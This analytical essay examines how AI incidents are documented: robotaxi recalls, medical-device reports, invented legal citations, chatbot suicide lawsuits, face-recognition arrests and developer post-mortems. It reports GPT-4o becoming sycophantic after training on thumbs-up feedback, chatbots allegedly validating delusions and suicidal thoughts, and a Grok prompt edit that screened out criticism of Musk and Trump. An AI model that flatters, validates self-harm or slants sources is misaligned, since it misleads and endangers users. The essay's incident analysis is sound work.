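Companies write these reports about their own crashes and may leave out the worst part. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, did so in 2023.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging.

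The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and then obtained the full video. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits and announced the decision in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

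The maximum penalty under the current order is much larger, at $27,874 per violation per day and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. That gives companies a good reason to be honest. But regulators caught Cruise because someone in government had seen enough video of the crash to ask questions. They would be much more likely to miss an omission in a report of a less dramatic crash.

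### Waymo and the school buses

The crash order has a bigger gap because it counts only physical impacts as crashes. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything, the order doesn't require a report. NHTSA learned of Waymo's school bus problem from the press. It opened its investigation on 17 October 2025, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The video in those reports came from Atlanta.

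Waymo gave the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

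Waymo found the earliest known case through its own monitoring. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then went past the bus. The company developed a fix in October and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo owned all the cars and had already changed their software, so the recall did not mean taking them off the road.

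The school district in Austin, Texas, wanted Waymo to do more than issue updates, which it wrote were "clearly not working as intended". Its complaint, published by Government Technology, described a Waymo passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo believed the updates were working as intended and refused to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

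On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the fix, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin that was picking up students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate companies, reconstructed the event from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a human remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

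The defect in the recall does not explain this case. The software had stopped the car and sent a human the right question, which the human answered incorrectly. Waymo's cars could therefore still have passed school buses after the company fixed that defect. The AI Incident Database's rules treat human operators as parts of the system, so the incorrect answer would still count as a system failure. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

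In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. This counts against the claim that the problem was solved, but it is weaker evidence about whether the fix helped. The faulty release had been widely in use for only about two months before the repair was complete, while the period afterwards was much longer and the fleet was growing. Judging whether the fix helped would require the number of incidents per month or, better, per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026),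 a blog post based on the agency's filing and press reports.

### Floodwater, closed freeways and wide turns

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. The flood washed it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). Nobody was hurt.

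NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May, covers 3,791 vehicles and describes only an interim remedy. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, and was still developing a permanent fix when it filed. The interim remedy is sensible, but it does not enable the cars to stop for deep water.

Waymo had more difficulty keeping its cars out of closed freeway lanes. One Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the software may have failed to recognise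 the construction zone or may have given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

On 5 November three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"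 warning*, 2026), but it paused freeway driving nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person is directing traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. So the June fix had not been enough, even though Waymo had thirteen incidents from the spring to learn from.

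On 26 August 2025, a robotaxi operated by Zoox, an Amazon company, made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox searched its driving data and found 62 cases, up to early December, of vehicles crossing the centre line or blocking a crosswalk near intersections. None led to a collision. Zoox recalled 332 vehicles in December and updated their software.

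A single odd turn on a Las Vegas street would be unlikely to make the news, and it would not have met the threshold in the crash order. Zoox found the other cases because it could search its whole fleet's records for the same behaviour. Being able to search those records is a major advantage over a news-based database, but it depends on the company looking and then deciding that what it found is a safety defect.

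Federal officials have begun to treat such behaviour as a separate problem. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

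### Crashes per mile

For most AI products, nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate, because they don't know how much people use the product. Robotaxi companies, however, can measure use in miles. NHTSA does not require them to report mileage, but Waymo publishes its own, so anyone can calculate its crashes per mile.

A study by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, makes a good worked example because the numbers are small. Waymo's driverless cars had three crashes with a reported injury in about 7.1 million miles:

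3 ÷ 7.1 = about 0.4 injury crashes per million miles

The researchers put the human rate in the same areas at 2.78 per million miles, which would mean about 20 such crashes over the same distance. With only three crashes, the fleet's observed rate could be lower than its true rate by chance. If crashes occur at random, the 95 per cent range for the true rate is about 0.1 to 1.2 per million miles, and even the top of that range is less than half the human rate.

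Waymo has since driven much further and reports similar gains. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes the company's figures of 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

Robotaxi crashes and miles are fairly easy to check. Most of the argument is over the human crash rate used for comparison. People often fail to report minor crashes, while a robotaxi company has to report almost all of them. Researchers can raise the human rate to allow for this, but then the result depends on how many unreported crashes they assume. City streets also have more crashes per mile than freeways, so a national average is the wrong comparison for a fleet that works mostly in cities.

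The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The usual baseline includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic braking. That seems right for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace the driving that people do now. Someone deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive home sober in a new car needs a lower baseline, and the robotaxi's safety advantage over it will be smaller. Empty robotaxis also complicate the comparison, because they have no occupants to injure.

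Waymo's interim flood remedy also makes its safety record harder to compare with that of human drivers. Keeping cars off roads that may flood is good for safety, but it removes some of the most dangerous miles from Waymo's record, while the crashes of people who still drive in storms stay in the human baseline. A fair comparison has to match the weather and the roads, and Waymo has the best data for doing that.

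Deaths are too rare for the same easy treatment. Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was safer than people. They took a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had exactly that rate *r*, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be about e^(−*rn*). The fleet needs enough miles to push that chance below 5 per cent:

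*n* = ln(20) ÷ *r* = about 275 million miles

Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week, according to NHTSA. At that pace it would have reached roughly 240 million by mid-November 2026, and its fleet has grown. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. It seems absurd to count that death against Waymo, but excluding it means judging fault, and the human baseline then has to exclude blameless drivers too.

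A rate also needs the right denominator, which for school bus violations is the number of stopped buses the cars encounter. Waymo received its 12 school bus citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, when its fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, so it received about one citation per 1.2 million miles. That is a poor measure of how the cars behave around school buses, because most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped bus and many violations presumably took place where there was no camera or police officer. Waymo may be able to calculate the number of violations per stopped bus, but outsiders can't.

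The calculation mostly fails for Level 2 systems because private owners drive the cars, some manufacturers never hear about crashes, and miles driven with the system on tend to be easier than the rest.

### Medical devices and MAUDE

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports on medical devices for much longer than NHTSA has collected them on self-driving cars. It publishes them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again, so MAUDE covers some near misses that the vehicle order leaves out. If the problem calls for urgent action to protect the public, the manufacturer has five working days to report it.

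Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. Reporting is optional for doctors and patients.

MAUDE records the role of AI poorly. The standard form was designed for devices in general and has no box for whether an algorithm contributed, so researchers have to match reports against the FDA's separate list of authorised AI-enabled devices. A match shows only that the product contains AI, so a report of an overheated cable on an AI-equipped ultrasound machine appears in the results alongside a report of a misread scan.

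The opposite mistake is probably worse. Suppose that software for reading X-rays and the radiologist both miss a small tumour, and a year later the patient learns she has cancer. Nobody saw the software malfunction, and the hospital may never connect the diagnosis to it. Even if someone files a report, it may not identify the software version, which the manufacturer could have replaced twice since the scan.

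Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked the MAUDE database to AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 through 2023. They found 943 reports for 823 devices. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, and most of the devices had none.

MAUDE does not record how often a device is used, so a device with no reports might be very safe, rarely used, or failing in ways that nobody notices. Babic and colleagues also found missing information and doubtful classifications of events. They argue that a system built around single malfunctions is badly suited to AI. An AI device's accuracy can decline gradually as patients or equipment come to differ from its training data, with no single scan standing out as the adverse event.

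A recall is better evidence of a defect than a MAUDE report, because it usually follows some investigation by the manufacturer. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

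A more recent Reuters article, *As AI enters the operating room* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports in MAUDE, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only about 115 of them, or 8 per cent, mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming, and even those need checking. Sixteen reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all sixteen and that its device had missed only one.

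### The TruDi navigation system

The most serious allegations in the Reuters investigation concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. It shows the surgeon the position of an instrument's tip on a scan of the patient's head taken before the operation. Accuracy matters because the sinuses are close to the brain and to the carotid arteries, which supply it with blood.

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to its TruDi device in 2021. In the roughly three years TruDi had been on sale before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between the change and late 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. Reuters counted at least ten injured patients. A surgeon reportedly punctured the base of one patient's skull, and two others had strokes after damage to a major artery.

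Two patients who had strokes, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued in Texas. They allege that TruDi misled their surgeon about where his instruments were, and that the product was arguably safer before Acclarent added AI. Ralph's lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of the new technology before putting it on the market.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking TruDi or its AI to any of the injuries. It says the reports establish only that surgeons were using the system during operations in which something went wrong. This is an accurate description of MAUDE reports. The FDA cautions that a report does not prove that a device caused the harm, and surgeons injured arteries in sinus operations long before they used AI.

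The increase is still hard to dismiss. Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). More hospitals may have bought TruDi, and surgeons may have become more willing to report problems, but those changes would have to be large to account for a roughly ninefold rise. The number of operations each year would settle part of the question, but MAUDE does not include it. Investigators would need the device's logs to settle the rest, which depends on whether the AI features were running in each operation and how far the displayed position was from the real one.

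## Court records: invented citations, chatbot lawsuits and mistaken arrests

The TruDi lawsuits could produce the evidence that MAUDE lacks. During discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The patients' lawyers can ask for the device's logs, its test results and the engineers' emails, which reporters rarely get to see.

A court file consists mostly of claims by parties trying to win their case. How much a document proves depends on what kind it is.

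| Document | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Complaint | What the person suing alleges |
| Answer | What the other side admits and denies |
| Testimony and company documents | Evidence, which the other side can challenge and a judge may seal |
| Ruling that a case may go ahead | The claim could succeed *if* the allegations are true |
| Settlement | Usually nothing about the facts, and it ends discovery |
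| Verdict or judge's findings | A finding; in a civil case, that something is more likely true than not |

Most cases about AI harm have produced documents from the top of this table and few from the bottom. Cases involving invented citations are the exception, because a judge can look up the cited case and see that it doesn't exist.

### Invented citations

A language model writes by predicting which text is likely to come next. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume, page and year, so a model can easily produce a realistic citation to a case that never happened. The software or the lawyer can only tell that it is false by checking it against a collection of real cases.

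Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, began collecting court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 to find out whether they were a real problem. He finds the decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. His public database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

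Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material. An accusation by the other side is not enough. He makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, which he describes as a judgment call.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases among the database's 2,184 on 12 October 2026, or 68 per cent. The share is high partly because Charlotin finds American court records easier to get than most. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Vaquill found a professional sanction marked in only 116 of those 587 entries. Others record a warning or an order to explain, though newspapers sometimes treat the database as a list of punished lawyers.

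The evidence that the material was false is usually solid, but the evidence that AI produced it is often weaker. About four out of five entries for American lawyers list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

People got citations wrong long before ChatGPT. Sobel, Liu and Park examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that roughly 6 per cent of citations were defective in every year, with no spike when generative AI arrived. They found it remarkably hard to tell an AI's invention from a human mistake at that scale, and they argue that courts should treat the two alike. Their abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026).

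That seems right for a judge, who has to deal with a useless citation either way. But someone counting AI incidents needs to know where the error came from. The missing spike also doesn't show that Charlotin's cases are imaginary, because even a thousand filings with invented cases would be hard to see among millions, especially against a background error rate of 6 per cent. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

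The number of cases per quarter may now be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. But the database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth-quarter count, so some of the new entries were probably older decisions that he had only just found, and the third-quarter figure may still rise.

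Some evidence also points against steady improvement. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than those GPT-4o models, inventing 6.57 per cent of its citations. Because GPT-5.1 is now an old model, the test is weaker evidence against Charlotin's explanation for 2026 than against the assumption that each new version improves.

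### From filing to sanction

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss a passenger's injury claim. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two men stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

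Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, responded very differently to errors in its own filing. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, and another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed errors in the citations. Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge, learned of them on the evening of Thursday 16 April, phoned Boies Schiller on Friday to apologise, and wrote to the judge on Saturday.

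In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations and that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy. The firm's compulsory training teaches them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm's ordinary citation check should still have caught the errors, but it also failed.

The firm attached a schedule of corrections to the motion and related papers, and Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don't Sanction Us For All These* (2026) counts roughly 40 of them. Many of the errors concern real cases. For *In re Soundview Elite*, the firm had to correct the volume, the page and the year. Dietderich blamed some of the motion's errors on AI, without naming the tool, and others at least partly on people. The schedule does not separate the two, so an outsider cannot use it to count the hallucinations.

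The letter is an admission rather than a finding by the judge, but it establishes the basic facts just as well. Atherton still lists Incident 1558 in the AI Incident Database as "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion", though the admission makes "reportedly" unnecessary. Incident 1555 in the same list is a Boies Schiller brief from July 2025 that allegedly cited a nonexistent case.

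Judges have made it clear that lawyers who own up can expect lighter penalties. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the federal appeals court in New Orleans fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the appeals court for the western states imposed fines of $2,500 each and six-month suspensions, and made much the same point. This gives lawyers a reason to admit to using AI, which should improve the court record over time, but it also gives them a reason to blame the product. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), one lawyer explains a bad filing by recalling that the makers of EVE, a drafting program, had promised safeguards against hallucinations.

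### When the tool was made for lawyers

Companies that sell AI to lawyers try to prevent invented cases like those in *Mata* by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches a collection of real legal documents and then writes from what it finds. This should make invented cases much less likely, but the model can still misquote a real case or cite one for a rule it doesn't contain.

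One example is *United States v. Farris*, a criminal appeal that the Sixth Circuit decided on 3 April 2026. The defendant's lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. Charlotin lists two false quotations from case law and one fabricated piece of legal commentary, but no invented cases. The court removed the lawyer from the appeal without pay and referred the matter to the bar. In a passage quoted by Vaquill, the court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

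The sanction is a finding about the lawyer, who had a duty to check the brief regardless of how it was written. It is much weaker evidence about CoCounsel. Westlaw was not a party to the appeal, so it had no occasion to produce its logs or defend its product. An engineer would want to know whether the tool retrieved the wrong passage, retrieved the right one and misquoted it, or produced text that the lawyer then changed, but the court did not need to determine this to discipline the lawyer.

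*Farris* is probably not an isolated case, however. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools that use retrieval. Those rates are for answers to test questions and include false statements about real cases, so they are not the share of citations that are fake.

The two cases also differ in whose intention the system departed from. No developer of a legal research tool intends it to misquote judges, so if CoCounsel produced the false quotations in *Farris*, they were a malfunction. Sullivan & Cromwell, the deployer in the other case, had foreseen this kind of malfunction, written a rule to contain it and trained its lawyers in the rule, but the human part of the system failed twice.

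### Chatbots, self-harm and delusion

In lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm, both sides usually accept that the conversations took place. They disagree about whether the chatbot caused the harm.

Megan Garcia brought one of the first such cases in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented personalities. She alleged that the company had designed the app to draw children into intimate, dependent relationships without adequate safeguards. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

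The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his suicide. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November. Four concerned deaths by suicide, and plaintiffs in the other three alleged that the chatbot had fed delusions or caused other psychological harm. Atherton describes another suit, from January 2026, over claims that ChatGPT "reinforced and romanticized" a Colorado man's suicidal thoughts before his death.

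Plaintiffs in most of these cases make a similar causal argument. They say the developer builds a chatbot that remembers personal details, sounds human and tends to agree with its user, all of which keep people talking. A lonely or unwell person comes to rely on it. When that person voices despair or a false belief, the chatbot goes along with it instead of objecting or calling for help, as a friend might. Several of the OpenAI cases concern GPT-4o, the model behind a 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering. The plaintiffs usually claim that the product was defectively designed and that the company failed to warn people about it.

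The families have unusually good evidence for the middle step of this argument, because the chat logs record what the chatbot wrote and when. But the logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Some of these people were already in danger, and being in crisis may lead a person to seek out a chatbot. The law does not require the chatbot to be the only cause, however. In California it generally has to be a substantial factor in the harm, and a vulnerable person can be harmed more easily than a healthy one.

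Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of Garcia's case continue. This was a procedural victory for Garcia. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and made no finding about what caused her son's death.

In November 2025, OpenAI filed an answer to the Raines' lawsuit, denying that ChatGPT caused their son's death. The company says that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards, which the company describes as misuse. His parents say that the product worked as designed and that the design was at fault.

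If OpenAI is right about the 100 warnings, it meant ChatGPT to steer people like Adam Raine towards help, so any reply that did the opposite would be a malfunction, even if the user had provoked it. OpenAI has publicly admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which supports this reading, although it was describing the product in general rather than Adam's conversations.

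In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. No jury in those cases will see what the companies' internal documents show about design choices. The OpenAI cases that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 still have "alleged" or "allegedly" in their titles. They include one over a California man's delusions and suicide attempt and one over a Montreal web developer's death.

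The OECD's monitor is less careful about this. It puts a group of claims into one entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025). According to one of the software-generated explanations attached to the entry, the presence of lawsuits "further supports the classification as an AI Incident" and the harm is "realized, not just potential". The deaths are real, but a lawsuit is evidence only that somebody blames the chatbot for them. A court would still have to decide what part the chatbot played.

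### Face searches and mistaken arrests

Police use face recognition to get a name for someone in a photo, often a frame from a security camera. The software converts the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for each photo in a collection, such as mugshots or driver's license photos. It then returns the closest faces in order of similarity. A person looks through these candidates and may pass one to a detective as a lead.

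The search will generally find *somebody*, even if the culprit's photo is not in the collection. Suppose that a collection holds 10 million faces and that the software wrongly rates one innocent face in a million as a close match:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 innocent lookalikes

If the culprit is missing from the database, all ten top candidates are innocent, though the first may still look very convincing. The similarity score measures how alike two images are, on a scale that the software's maker chose. Because the culprit may be missing, a score of 93 per cent does not mean a 93 per cent chance that the police have the right man.

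A search reportedly scored Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber in Florida, as a 93 per cent match for a man suspected of trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, across the state from Dillon's home. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The AI Incident Database dates Kimberlee Williams's case to June 2021 and records an allegation that Maryland police relied on a "facial recognition lead" in wrongly arresting and detaining her. Atherton also lists a Tennessee woman who reportedly spent months in jail over a fraud case in North Dakota, purportedly because of the same kind of error.

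The software in these cases probably did not malfunction if all it did was find a face that resembled the one in the picture, since that is what its developer built it to do. It would be a malfunction if, say, the culprit's photo was in the collection and the software ranked a much less similar face above it, but an arrest of the wrong person does not show that this happened.

The arresting officer may also be at fault. Police departments commonly describe a face match as a lead that needs independent support, such as a phone record placing the person near the crime, or the stolen goods. Under such a rule, an officer who arrests someone on the match alone departs from what the deployer intended. Checking where Dillon was that day would have been a reasonable start.

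The procedure itself can also be at fault, which is easier to miss because everyone may have followed it. For example, a detective may put a photo of the software's top candidate into a line-up, and a witness may pick it out. The software chose that candidate because he resembles the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit's face fairly well may choose him for the same reason. The line-up is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. If the department's rules accept it as confirmation, an officer can follow every rule and still arrest an innocent person.

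The allegations about Dillon and Kimberlee Williams suggest that the officer or the procedure was at fault, rather than the software. Determining which would require the department's written policy and an account of what the detectives did between the search and the arrest, the kinds of evidence that discovery often produces. If the allegations are true, all three arrests would still count as AI incidents, because without the search the police would probably never have had the person's name.

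A case in Detroit improved police procedure without reaching a verdict. Police there arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a shoplifting he had not committed, after a face search produced his old driving licence photo. He learned that software was involved only because a detective questioning him remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Under the settlement of June 2024, Detroit's officers may not arrest anyone based on a face search alone. They also may not put a candidate from a search into a line-up unless other evidence links that person to the crime.

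## Developers' accounts of failures in products

After a widely noticed failure, some AI companies publish an account of what went wrong, often called a post-mortem. These accounts are the best public source on causes because only the company can see what it changed in training, what hidden instructions the model had, which systems an agent had permission to use and what the agent did in them. The company can publish its logs and test results whenever it likes, while lawyers usually have to sue to see them.

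The company also decides what to leave out. It may be facing lawsuits, it wants to keep its customers, and it would rather blame a bug it has fixed than a decision by its managers. Its engineers may also be wrong about the cause. A post-mortem is most believable when it embarrasses the company or outsiders can check it.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent information, but the model became sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy.

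By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI traced the problem to the last stage of training, when the model writes responses to a prompt and several "reward signals" score each response for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and the other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

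In an invented example of how this can happen, a user says she will quit her job and put her savings into a weak business idea. The main signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. The final score is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs signal | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
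| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The frank reply scores higher in every row except the last. Three engineers could each shift the weights by 0.1, test their own change against the first row and find nothing wrong, yet the three changes together would make the model flatter users. OpenAI similarly explained that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's real system has more signals than this example, and the company did not publish their weights.

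OpenAI also explained why its checks had missed the problem. Before a release, it runs automated tests, asks experienced staff to chat with the model, checks for safety and tries the model on a small number of users. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the trial liked the new version. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some of the experienced staff felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results from the tests and the trial and decided to release the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

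The user trial was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used to train the update. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would probably do well in the trial.

OpenAI restored the old version and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also promised to explain known limitations when it announces updates, including small ones.

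This was OpenAI's second account. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, did not attribute the failure to any one decision in such detail and emphasized the difficulty of serving 500 million weekly users with one default personality. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

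A less innocent explanation is that flattery keeps people talking. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns that companies may tune their chatbots' sycophancy to hold users' attention and show them more advertisements. OpenAI describes the April change as unintended, which outsiders cannot check without its internal messages. But the company also admitted overruling its own testers, which it did not need to do if it only wanted an excuse. Users could see the flattery but could not have known about the thumbs signal or the testers' doubts.

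The dates in OpenAI's account also matter for the lawsuits over GPT-4o. The faulty version was in use for about five days in April 2025. Atherton lists the case of Michael Lines, a Californian whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced, under 28 March 2025, nearly a month before the update. If that date is right, the update cannot have started his troubles, and reversing it would not have removed their cause.

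### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to people who tag it in posts on X. Its behavior is strongly affected by its system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A developer can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, so an edit can quickly fix a chatbot or break it.

In February 2025, users found one such change in Grok's prompt, which was open to inspection. It was an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", Fortune (2025) reported. He added that Musk had not been involved and that the episode showed the value of open prompts.

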